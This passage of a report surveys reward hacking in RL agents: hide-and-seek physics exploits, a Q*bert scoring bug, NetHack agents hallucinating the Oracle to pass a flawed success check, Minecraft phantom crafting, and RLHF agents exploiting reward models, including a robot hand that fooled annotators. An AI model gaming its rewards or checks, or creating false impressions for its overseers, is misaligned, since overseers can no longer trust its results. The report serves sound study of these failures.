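| DeceptiCoins, largest level | Taking the nearest coins shuts off a path with more | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| WaferThinMints | Nine mints earn a point each, but a tenth kills the player and costs 20 | −6.2 | 8.8 |
| Invest | Paying a banker costs points now and returns more later | 69.6 | 190.1 |
| Flower | Flowers are worth more the longer they grow | 228.9 | 605.0 |

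A2C found the better path on the smallest level of DeceptiCoins and came close to the best planner on the next, but on the largest it took the nearby coins instead. A potential-based bonus might help with this kind of trap, since it could draw the agent towards the distant coins without changing which path is best.

A2C got its worst result on WaferThinMints, where it scored below all six planners, although the A2C agents were still improving when training stopped. A planner can detect that the tenth mint is deadly by simulating its next move, but A2C had to learn this from experience, even though each of the previous nine mints had earned a reward.

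In Invest, untrained agents ran into all three bankers by chance and scored fairly well. As they trained, they learned to avoid the immediate loss and stopped using the bankers one by one. They later went back to the one with the quickest return, which took 3 points and gave back 5 after 30 time steps. After investing, each agent ran to a far corner and waited for its points, though standing next to the banker would have let it invest again sooner. The trip took about as long as the banker took to return the points, so the reward tended to arrive when the agent reached the corner. Bontrager and colleagues compare this to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which received food at regular intervals regardless of what they did and developed elaborate dances, as if the dancing brought the food. Even with this habit, A2C beat five of the six planners.

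In Flower, the agent got worse as it practised. Seeds are worth nothing at first but grow into flowers worth up to 10 points. After the agent picks a flower and moves away, a new seed starts growing. Early in training, the agent was slow and clumsy, so the flowers had time to mature. Then it learned an efficient circuit and returned to each plant sooner, picking it before it was worth much. Bontrager and colleagues suspect that some planners did better only because they were worse at collecting flowers.

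## The hide-and-seek agents that exploited the physics engine

The boat drove in circles because the game's score rewarded the wrong thing. A few years later, OpenAI researchers built a game of hide-and-seek with a reward close to what they wanted, but the agents exploited faults in the software. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment, which tested whether competition would lead agents to use tools without any reward for doing so.

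### The game and its six strategies

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an arena with randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine boxes and two ramps. The MuJoCo physics engine calculates how everything moves and collides. An agent can push itself in any direction, grab a nearby object and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers cannot move, the hiders prepare, and nobody earns any reward. At each step after that, every hider gets 1 if the whole team is out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. If the whole team stays hidden for 100 of the remaining 144 steps, each hider finishes with 100 − 44 = 56 points.

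This gives a hider a reason to protect its teammates. If each of three hiders had an independent 80% chance of being out of sight, all three would be hidden only 0.8³ = 51% of the time, for an average reward of about 0.02 per step. A lone hider with the same chance would average 0.6.

The agents learned by self-play, which means training against copies or earlier versions of oneself. Whenever one team improved, the other faced a harder game. According to Thor Benson's 2019 article for Inverse, they played nearly 500 million games in five days, with about 4,000 running at once. New strategies appeared in this order:

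| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start of training | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| 25 million | Hiders lock boxes together, or against walls, to make a shelter |
| 100 million | Seekers push ramps up to the shelter and jump in |
| 110 million | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the shelter |
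| 458 million | Hiders lock the spare boxes as well |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the others from Baker and colleagues, who had expected locking the ramps to be the final strategy. When the researchers used a quarter of the usual amount of experience for each update to the network, the agents never learned to lock the ramps away.

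### Running away, riding boxes and removing ramps

In early versions of the game, the arena had no edge. Dharna and colleagues report that hiders used their head start to grab a wall and back away from the seekers forever, keeping it between them as a screen, and always won. Packt Hub, summarising OpenAI's account, says hiders ran off with a box, but only rarely. The researchers put walls around the arena and added a penalty of 10 for agents that strayed too far outside it.

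The frequency of a penalty for going outside matters as much as its size. A hider that spent all 144 steps outside and unseen would earn 144 points, so losing 10 points once would hardly deter it. Losing 10 at every step would bring its total to 144 × (1 − 10) = −1,296. The arena's layout also matters. When Baker and colleagues trained a lone hider in arenas without walls, it ran away using boxes as movable shields, and the later strategies never appeared.

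Box riding exploited a different flaw, which let a seeker move a box while standing on it. Locking a ramp stops seekers from moving it, but they can still climb it. A seeker would drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and grab it. The seeker could then ride the box across the arena and jump into the shelter.

This wouldn't work outside a simulator. A person who stands on a crate and pulls at it doesn't move, because their feet push the crate back as hard as their hands pull it forward. In the game, an agent's movement command applies a force directly to its body, even when the agent isn't touching the ground. Grabbing the box attaches it to the agent, so the force moves both.

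A designer could fix this by switching off the force whenever an agent leaves the floor. Baker and colleagues don't describe such a fix, only that the hiders learned to lock the boxes. This defence was partial, and the hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered it, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than lone hiders, and teams of three locked 36% more.

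Hiders also learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner of the arena at just the right angle, which sent them through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Physics engines usually allow solid objects to overlap slightly before pushing them apart, so a shove at an awkward angle can sometimes force one object through another. Baker and colleagues don't describe fixing the collisions, but in a simpler version of the game they penalised agents for taking objects outside, which removes the incentive even if the bug remains. Packt Hub reports that seekers could also use ramps to launch themselves upwards, by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

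OpenAI says that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics. The reward alone would not have revealed these exploits, because the game is zero-sum and a steady average reward can mean that both teams are improving or that neither is. The researchers also tracked how far boxes and ramps moved, but box movement in the main part of the game rose only slightly when seekers began riding boxes. But anyone watching a recording would notice a seeker gliding around on a box or a ramp disappearing through a wall, which makes these Level 2 failures.

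### Error or invention?

The researchers had hoped for creative play. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team hadn't expected box riding to happen, "but it was exciting when it did." Their paper counts it as one of the six strategies that show how much agents can learn through competition, but also lists it among "unwanted behaviors" that better environments should prevent.

The reward does not distinguish climbing a ramp from riding a box. Both use an object to get over a wall, and both earn points because a seeker ends up seeing a hider. They differ only in that box riding breaks an unwritten rule that things should move as they do in the real world. Dharna and colleagues say the designers wanted strategies like those a person might try, without exploiting flaws in the physics. The agents could not tell flaws from ordinary physics because they had experienced only the simulator.

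One way to separate the two is to ask whether a strategy would still work in a more accurate simulator. Climbing a ramp would, but riding a box would not. Box riding is good evidence that competition can keep producing new strategies long after the designers expect it to stop, but it is useless to someone who wants to transfer the skill to a robot. Technology Decisions' *AI plays hide-and-seek, finds new strategies along the way* reports Baker saying that such surprises could become a safety problem in more complex environments, but that they also offered hope that AI could solve problems.

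In another of the team's games, the agents broke an unwritten rule other than realistic physics. Three hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from two seekers, who could not move for the first half of the game. The hiders pushed the immobilized seekers into a corner and trapped them there with long boxes, rather than building a large fort around the food as Baker and colleagues had expected.

This trap doesn't depend on faulty physics, although children playing the game would probably call it cheating. The agents still trapped the seekers when the researchers changed the reward. The researchers originally penalised hiders for going near the walls after the preparation period. When they removed the penalty, the agents learned the trap in half the time, and one hider stayed inside it with the seekers. When they applied the penalty throughout the game, the hiders stayed in the middle and used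 a long box to push the seekers into the corner.

### Nearly a million points in Q*bert

Commercial games have bugs too. In the Atari game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours, and reaches the next level after changing them all. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) evolved agents for this and seven other Atari games instead of training them with reinforcement learning. The program made 798 copies of a neural network, each with small random changes, and had each copy play one game. It then combined the 50 best into a new network, giving the highest scorers the most weight, and repeated the process. This method uses only the final score of each game, without determining which actions earned the points.

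One evolved agent finished the first level and then jumped from cube to cube, apparently at random. For reasons the researchers did not know, the game did not advance to the second level, the cubes began to blink, and the agent's score rose rapidly to nearly 1 million by the time limit.

The agent could not always trigger the bug. It got a low score in 22 of 30 test games, which differed only in their starting conditions. Its average of 263,242 was therefore well above its score in most games and well below its score when the trick worked. The agents from the other two training runs averaged only 16,673 and 5,137.

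Chrabaszcz and colleagues count this among their algorithm's successes, since they wanted to see how well a simple form of evolution could play. But the bug makes the average a poor measure of how well the agent plays Q*bert. The more specialised evolution method they compared it with scored 12,775 at best, about a twentieth of that average. Evolution found the bug here, but a reinforcement learning agent that stumbled on it would also be rewarded for repeating it.

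An evolved agent also farmed points in Q*bert without exploiting a bug. It waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so it could do this repeatedly. Stopping this would mean changing the scoring or the extra-life rule.

### StarCraft agents that let someone else fight

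The StarCraft agents that let enemy shields regrow also found a fault in the software connecting them to the game, which Jakob Foerster described to Dharna and colleagues. The team was training agents without reward shaping, and the rewards were rising as hoped. When the researchers watched some battles, they saw the soldiers running out of the area where the learning agents controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player, a fairly good fighter, then took over.

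Without shaping, the agents' reward presumably depended on the result of the battle. The researchers cared about that result, but they also wanted the agents to do the fighting themselves, which the software didn't require. Agents need to learn only one simple habit to leave the area, whereas winning a battle properly requires several agents to learn precise movements and coordinate their attacks.

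The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer take over. This is a Level 2 failure because watching a battle was enough to expose it. It comes close to Level 3, though, because someone who saw only the rising rewards would have thought training was going well.

### Monsters that never fire

People wrote the code that all these agents exploited. In some experiments, the environment is instead a neural network, often called a world model, that has learned to imitate a game. Dharna and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers increasingly train agents in world models. A world model can run faster than the original game, and an agent trained in one may need less experience of the game itself.

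Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, tried this with a level of the shooting game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the player survives by dodging them. The reward is the number of steps survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The researchers recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained one network to compress each screen into 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They then evolved a very small network, the controller, to choose moves inside this imitation of Doom.

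In some early games, the controller found two tricks that don't exist in the real game. It could move in a way that kept the monsters from ever firing, and if a fireball began to form, it could make it vanish by moving a certain way.

Learned simulators are prone to this kind of failure because they are least accurate in situations missing from their training data. Here, the data came from random play, and a trained agent plays differently. Training also favors policies that exploit errors to raise their score. If a simulator scores 9,999 of 10,000 policies correctly but greatly overrates the other, a thorough search will select the overrated one. The controller also had the advantage of reading the internal state of the network that predicted the game, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

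Their remedy was to make the simulator more random. It predicts probabilities, which the software adjusts using a setting called temperature, τ. When the simulator chooses between distinct outcomes, the software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a monster has a 5% chance of firing, that chance stays at 5% when τ is 1 and rises to about 7% when τ is 1.15. When τ is 0.1, it falls below one in a trillion, so the monster effectively never fires.

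The researchers trained controllers at five temperatures and then tested each one in the real game:

| Temperature | Average steps survived in the learned simulator | Average steps survived in real Doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller got an almost perfect score in the simulator but did worse in the real game than random play, which survived for 210 steps. A temperature of 1.15 gave the best result in the real game, well above the 750 steps needed to count as solving the task. The higher temperature added randomness, which made the simulator's mistakes harder to exploit, since a trick that depends on an exact sequence of events often fails when the sequence varies. Too much randomness made the simulated game so hard that the controller learned less.

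A high score in the simulator was therefore no evidence of skill, which only a test in the real game could show. The simulator is also harder to fix than a physics engine, where a programmer can correct the rule that lets an agent push itself through the air. The simulator is a neural network, so it has no separate line of code that controls when monsters fire.

For harder games, Ha and Schmidhuber propose training in rounds. The agent plays the real game, the researchers add recordings of its play to the simulator's training data, and they retrain both the agent and the simulator. The simulator would learn from the situations the agent reaches, including those where its earlier predictions were wrong. Each round would produce a new simulator with somewhat different errors, so the agent would still need testing in the real game.

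## The NetHack agent that hallucinated its target

In the Doom experiment, a test in the real game exposed the controller's tricks. Researchers who trained agents on NetHack in 2023 had no such test, because their agents were already playing the real game. The agents were also succeeding at a task on which nobody had reported meaningful progress without recordings of human play. The researchers discovered the exploit only when they looked at how the successful agents played.

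The agent's task is to find the Oracle, a character who lives between the fifth and ninth levels of the dungeon. NetHack generates a new dungeon for every game, so the agent can't memorise the route. It has to find the stairs on each level, fight stronger monsters as it descends and eat often enough not to starve. It receives a reward of 50 for reaching the Oracle and nothing before then.

### From game messages to a reward

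In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) gave their agent a second, more frequent reward that drew on a language model's general knowledge. NetHack displays a short message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" The researchers took 500,000 pairs of screens from games played by agents at different stages of training. For each pair, they asked Meta's language model Llama 2 which message, if either, suggested better play. Their prompt gave killing monsters, collecting gold and going down stairs as examples of good play.

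They then trained a reward model, a small network that gives each message a number r. The numbers have to fit Llama's choices according to this formula:

P(Llama prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

For example, if message A has a value of 2 and message B has a value of 0, the formula gives an 88% chance that Llama prefers A. Training adjusts the values until the predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

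Before using these values as rewards, the researchers set the lower half of them to zero. They also divided each reward by the cube of the number of times its message had appeared in the current game. A message worth 1 the first time is worth 1/8 the second time and 1/27 the third, and can never earn more than about 1.2 in total. This guards against loops like the one that trapped the boat in its lagoon. Without this division, the agent got stuck repeatedly trying to interact with armour and weapons, which the available actions did not let it use.

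Finally, they trained an agent by reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of the message reward and the task's own reward. The agent chose its moves without using Llama 2.

Surprisingly, an agent trained only on the message reward got a higher NetHack score than an agent trained on the score itself. It was also less likely to kill its pet, the kitten or little dog that players start with. Killing the pet earns points and leaves more monsters for the player to score from. The agent trained on the score killed its pet in 99% of games, compared with 33% for the agent trained on messages.

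### An Oracle on the first level

With both rewards, the agent completed the Oracle task in about 30% of games according to Klissarov and colleagues, or 40% according to Dharna and colleagues. An agent with only the task reward made no meaningful progress. Neither did agents with any of three novelty rewards: random network distillation, which the Montezuma's Revenge agent used, and two newer methods, E3B and NovelD. Giving every message the same value also failed, so the agent's success depended on Llama's preferences.

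But the successful agent almost never went past the first level. Pierluca D'Oro, who led the project with Martin Klissarov, describes what it did instead in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*:

1. The agent stays on the first level, surviving for thousands of turns, until a monster called a yellow mold appears.
2. It kills the mold and eats the corpse, which makes it hallucinate.
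3. The game now draws monsters as randomly chosen creatures and characters.
4. The agent lets a monster come close and doesn't attack it.
5. The game happens to draw that monster as the Oracle, and the software declares the task complete.

The success check looks only for the Oracle's symbol in a cell near the agent's own symbol. It takes no account of hallucination.

A reader of D'Oro's post objected that this should rarely work. NetHack has about 385 types of monster, so the agent would have to spend around 137 turns beside a monster to have a 30% chance of seeing the Oracle, and would probably die first. One of the project's leaders investigated and found another trick. Pressing Enter changes the hallucination without advancing the game's clock, so the monster never gets a turn to attack. If every press picks one of the 385 types with equal chance, the probability of seeing the Oracle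 at least once in 1,000 presses is 1 − (384/385)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 93%.

D'Oro calls this wireheading, because the agent interferes with the sensory information that determines its reward. It falls between Level 2 and Level 3 in this report's ranking. Anyone who watched a whole game could see that the agent stayed near the entrance, but the success rate alone looked like a breakthrough. Short clips might not have revealed much either, since sensible players also kill monsters, eat them and avoid fights. *MONA* (2025) warns that exploits spread over several steps can be much harder to detect than a single undesired action. When people can't understand an agent's strategy, it may be a good one that they never discovered or a bad one that earns more reward than it should.

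### Two changes that ended the hallucinations

Klissarov and colleagues changed the check to count success only when the agent was not hallucinating. A newly trained agent still found the Oracle, though less often. The agent had therefore learned real skill from the message reward, and the exploit had been an easier way to use it.

For the other change, the researchers left the faulty check in place and reworded the prompt for Llama 2, keeping nearly the same meaning. The new version used the word "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked for comments on uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement towards the game's goal. An agent trained on the resulting preferences went down through the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. Agents trained with the two prompts did not differ significantly in their ordinary NetHack scores. Someone reading the prompts probably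 could not have predicted which one would lead to hallucinations.

Klissarov and colleagues named the problem "misalignment by composition" because neither reward produced the exploit by itself. With only the task reward, the agent was too unskilled to find the exploit, and with only the message reward, it had no reason to look for the Oracle. The messages that Llama rated highly included several about killing monsters and two that offered the player a corpse to eat, which may have led the agent to try the yellow mold. The task's success check was flawed from the start, but an agent had to survive for thousands of turns before it could exploit the flaw.

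### Do stronger agents exploit more?

Dharna and colleagues report the researchers' speculation that Motif searched the game more powerfully than earlier methods, and so encountered rarer parts of it. One of Motif's experiments fits this, as the agent completed the original Oracle task much more consistently when the largest version of Llama 2 judged the messages than when either of two smaller versions did. But the reworded prompt produced an agent that was skilled enough to descend through the dungeon and still did not learn the exploit. Skill seems to have been necessary for this exploit but not sufficient.

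Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested the effect of capability more directly in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine flawed proxy rewards across four environments, trained agents on each and separately measured the true reward, which represented what a designer would want. They mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some environments, they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations.

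| Environment | Agent's job | Proxies tested | True reward fell as networks grew | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Drive some of the cars on a busy road | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID-19 | Tighten or loosen social distancing rules | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Blood glucose | Give insulin to a patient with diabetes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Fly a plane over a river | 2 | 0 | 0 |

One of the sudden drops came from rewarding cars' average speed instead of short journey times. The agent controlled a car joining a motorway from a side road. Agents with small networks merged, slowing the other traffic slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped the car on the side road and left it there.

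An example with invented numbers shows why this earns more reward. Suppose nine cars are on the motorway and a tenth is waiting to join. If it merges, all ten travel at 20 metres per second, and each takes 50 seconds to cover a kilometre. If it stays put, the nine travel at 25 metres per second and each takes 40 seconds, while the tenth sits still for the full 300 seconds of the simulation.

| Agent's choice | Average speed (proxy) | Average journey time (what the designer cares about) |
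|---|---|---|
| Merge | 20 metres per second | 50 seconds |
| Stay on the side road | 22.5 metres per second | 66 seconds |

Proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most of the nine cases, including some where the true reward later fell, so a designer who checked the correlation on weak agents would have been reassured. Tests on small networks were similarly poor predictors of the sudden drops in larger ones. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a policy that people had already approved. Each of the three detectors they reported did little better than guessing on at least one task.

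These results give limited support to the claim that stronger agents exploit more. Pan and colleagues designed the proxies to be flawed, so five failures out of nine is weak evidence of how often ordinary rewards fail. Some of the failures also depend on what counts as the true goal. In the glucose environment, larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The researchers' true reward was the expected cost of treatment, and the extra insulin cost more than it saved in hospital visits, so they counted this as a failure, though a patient with good insurance might prefer the larger network.

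Riverraid was the only game of the four and the main exception. One proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and earned more points for passing checkpoints, so proxy and score rose together. Some agents still found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything. The other proxy penalised jerky movement too lightly. With that proxy, larger networks did no harm, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

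In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) analysed 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments, including Atari games. They varied the reward and found that exploitation depended significantly on how often rewards came and how closely they matched the true objective.

### Phantom crafting in Minecraft

In a counterexample from Minecraft, an agent's better knowledge of the game seems to have prevented an exploit. Minecraft players gather materials and craft them into tools, which let them gather better materials. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) aimed to train an agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, using a mouse and keyboard as a person would. Random exploration had almost no chance of working, because collecting a single log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, even when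 the agent is already facing a tree. An agent that attacks half the time would manage that about once in a quintillion tries.

They therefore started with imitation. They paid people to play while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements, and used about 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a network to work out a player's actions from video. They used this network to label the actions in about 70,000 hours of online videos, then trained a second network, the foundation model, to imitate the players. Finally, they trained the foundation model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each item on the way to the pickaxe, such as 1 point for a crafting table and 4 for an iron pickaxe.

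Dharna and colleagues describe a glitch in the game's recipe book. If a player clicks on an item in the book and closes the inventory quickly enough, the item appears in the inventory even though the player hasn't crafted it or used any materials. The item is unusable, but the reward software counted it, and the agent learned to collect rewards for these phantom items. A phantom crafting table can't be used to make a wooden pickaxe, so the agent had trouble getting any further.

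The researchers also tried training the foundation model further to imitate videos of the first few minutes of play before starting reinforcement learning. This "early-game" agent did not learn phantom crafting. It reached an average reward of 25, compared with about 13 for the agent without the extra training. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players given the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57% of games and a diamond pickaxe in 12%.

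The rewards help explain the difference. The items after a crafting table, up to and including the first iron pickaxe, are worth 20 points in total. Suppose an agent with a real table collects all of them in one game in 1,000 and none in the rest. A real table is then worth an average of 0.02 points more than a phantom one, which is quicker to make and uses no wood. If the agent collects them all in half its games, the real table is worth 10 points more. Practice at the early game therefore made it worthwhile to craft a real table. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent that has learned the later steps would abandon the glitch even if it rediscovered it, because using it would lower its total reward.

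The training method probably helped as well. Baker and colleagues penalised the agent for moving away from the policy it had learned by imitation, and gradually reduced this penalty to about 14% of its original size after 4,000 rounds of training. Before reinforcement learning began, the early-game model made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the foundation model, so the penalty kept it closer to proper crafting when the glitch was most attractive.

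The two accounts of the weaker agent don't fit together well. Dharna and colleagues report that it failed to learn even what it needed to make a pickaxe, and that the researchers blamed phantom crafting. But in 2022, Baker and colleagues wrote that it had learned to mine iron ore, which requires a stone pickaxe. They thought it got no further because the foundation model was so unlikely to try smelting the ore. Phantom crafting may have held the agent back in only some of its games.

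Greater skill had opposite effects in NetHack and Minecraft because the exploits were rewarded differently. Hallucinating the Oracle earned the full reward and ended the task, so the agent lost no reward by skipping the dungeon. A phantom crafting table earned one point but kept the agent from earning many more. It was a local optimum, like dying on purpose in Road Runner, and an agent could escape it by learning to play better. In principle, the incentive to cheat would return at the end of the Minecraft task, with the diamond pickaxe. No other reward depends on owning one, and the researchers did not limit how many they would reward, so even an expert agent would gain from the glitch if it worked for that item.

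*SpecBench* (2026) found a pattern closer to the Minecraft result among agents that write software. Weak and strong models both passed nearly all the tests they could see, but stronger models did better on hidden tests of whether the program worked. Even the strongest did somewhat worse on the hidden tests than on the visible ones.

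## Atari agents trained on human judgement

When Clark and Amodei described the circling boat in 2016, they suggested that even a little human feedback might have prevented it. Amodei then joined Christiano, Leike and colleagues in testing the idea on Atari games and simulated robots. The agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) trained without access to any written reward. People compared short clips of play, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on the reward model's output. Motif later did the same with a language model in place of the people.

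The method taught agents to play several games well, but some agents learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. These are Level 3 failures. In three games, the predicted reward rose while the agent played worse and worse. The researchers could see the decline because they had access to the Atari game scores, which they hid from the agent. A designer without a written reward would have only the predicted reward to judge the agent by.

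### From comparisons to a reward

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent plays, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to increase the predicted reward.
2. The software picks pairs of clips from the agent's play, each one to two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls a tie or declines to compare them.
3. The reward model trains on the answers, which changes the reward for the agent's next games.

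The reward model predicts a reward for each step of play and adds these up over a clip. The totals for two clips, R₁ and R₂, go into the formula that Motif later used for game messages:

P(person prefers clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Predicted rewards of 3 and 1 for two clips imply an 88% chance that the person prefers the first, and so do predictions of 103 and 101. The person's answers can therefore be used to learn only the differences in reward between clips, so the software has to rescale the predictions before the agent trains on them.

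People sometimes press the wrong key, even when the clips are very different. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, which lowers the 88% to 0.9 × 88% + 5% = 84%. This assumption also keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%, so one careless answer about a pair where the better clip is obvious has less influence on the reward model.

The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. People can also judge behaviour that they can't demonstrate or easily define. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. A reward that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a much less elegant backflip, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). In the driving game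 Enduro, which rewards overtaking, the researchers used comparisons to train an agent to stay level with the other cars instead.

For the main Atari experiments, contractors made 5,500 comparisons in each of seven games, spending three to five seconds on each comparison. In Enduro, the agent trained on their feedback played better than one trained with the same algorithm on the real score, because the contractors rewarded any progress towards passing a car. In Q*bert, the agent never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

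### Endless rallies and an empty grasp

Christiano and colleagues also tried training the reward model only on human comparisons of early clips, then leaving it fixed while the agent kept learning. They tested this in Pong, where two players bat a ball back and forth and each scores when the other misses. In some runs, the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. Its rallies became extremely long and repeated the same sequence of events over and over.

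In this test a program made the comparisons and always preferred the clip with the higher game score, so human error can't explain this. Christiano and colleagues attribute it to the agent's behaviour changing during training, so that the early clips captured only part of the true reward. Early in training, a Pong agent misses many balls and rarely scores, so its clips probably taught the reward model a lot about missing and little about scoring. An agent that returned every ball would then have done nearly everything the model had learned to reward.

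People trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by judging its attempts, but they saw the scene from only one angle. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. More comparisons from the same angle would have reinforced the trick, since the reward model was correctly predicting what people would say. The hand arguably belongs in Level 4, because its movements gave people a false belief. It could do this without a model of what they believed, because trial and error favoured whatever positions they approved of.

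### Nine games with an expert's help

The largest of these Atari studies came a year later, from some of the same researchers. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tried to overcome two limits of comparisons. An agent that explores at random produces clips that differ little in quality, and a person comparing clips supplies only a few hundred bits of information an hour. The researchers therefore added demonstrations by an expert game tester, who played each game three to nine times.

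The agent first learned to imitate the expert. The annotator then compared 500 pairs of clips from the agent's play, and the reward model trained on the answers. In some versions, the software also created 1,000 comparisons by pairing the agent's clips with the expert's and marking the expert's as better. The agent then played for 50 million steps. Every 100,000 steps, the software updated the reward model with new comparisons, which eventually brought the total to 6,800.

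In most experiments, the annotator was a program that preferred whichever clip had earned more points. This let the researchers run many experiments and measure how closely the reward model matched the real score. The table shows average scores for runs with the extra comparisons, for the expert, and for an agent that had the same demonstrations but trained on the game's own score.

| Game | Expert | Agent trained on the reward model | Agent trained on the real score |
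|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The agent came close to the results of training on the game's real score, even though the annotator compared clips covering less than 1% of its play. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons without demonstrations made no progress. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

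The poor result in Seaquest came partly from how the researchers set up the task. The player steers a submarine that has to surface for air. To avoid giving the agent hints, the researchers hid the signal that a game had ended, and the annotating program applied a small penalty instead. The agent never learned to surface, because it gained more from the extra time shooting enemies than it lost when the game ended. Comparisons also don't show the size of a reward. An annotator who prefers 11 points to 10 gives the same answer as one who prefers 100 to 10, so the reward model had trouble learning how much more rescuing divers was worth than shooting enemies.

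### Training on a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, even though they had a fully trained reward model from the start. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, with the predicted reward rising sharply while the real score collapsed.

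One cause was that the reward model timed rewards poorly. It matched the real score fairly well over 1,000 steps but less well over 25, the length of a clip. To see how an agent could exploit this, suppose that clips in which the player picks up a key always beat clips in which nothing happens. The annotator's answers don't identify which step earned the points, so the reward model might predict 0.1 for each of the ten steps leading up to the key. These predictions add up to 1 for the clip, and the model predicts the annotator's choices well. But an agent that shuffles back and forth just short of the key could collect 0.1 on every step, or 100 over 1,000 steps, without ever picking it up.

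The reward model could make this mistake because its training data contained no shuffling. The original agent went for the key, so the annotator never had to judge anything else. A new agent begins with different random choices and may reach situations the first one never did. The reward model still assigns scores in those situations, but nobody has checked them, and training draws the agent towards scores that are too high, just as it drew the Doom controller towards the errors in its learned simulator.

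Fresh feedback can correct the error once the agent begins to exploit it. In the example, a 25-step clip of shuffling has a predicted total reward of 2.5, so the reward model gives it an 82% chance of being preferred to a clip in which the player takes the key. The annotator chooses the key, and the reward model learns to predict less reward for shuffling. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when they froze the reward model. With continued feedback, the score sometimes fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the annotator made mistakes.

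These temporary drops are unsurprising because the software chose clips at random and sent annotators fewer pairs to compare as training went on. The published schedule works out at roughly 50 comparisons per 100,000 steps at the start and five at the end. If a new exploit took up 10% of the agent's play late in training, about one pair in five would include it, which is about one pair per 100,000 steps. Annotators worked in batches about every six hours, and the agent took around 1.2 million steps in that time. A harmful but rare behaviour could go unjudged for much longer.

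### What human feedback costs and what it misses

Ibarz and colleagues assumed a rate of 750 comparisons an hour, so 6,800 comparisons would take about nine hours. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. That is affordable for one Atari agent, but a frozen reward model can't safely train the next one, so people need to keep watching each new agent while it learns. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* points out that people had to review only about 0.1% of an agent's behaviour, but that this could still mean several thousand pairs of clips, too many for real-world problems.

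Feedback during training also can't correct the annotators' own idea of good play. Ibarz and colleagues repeated some experiments with contractors in place of the program. The results were similar in most games and better in Beamrider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors were told to judge only the outcome they could see in each clip, but they seem to have tried to teach the agent as well.

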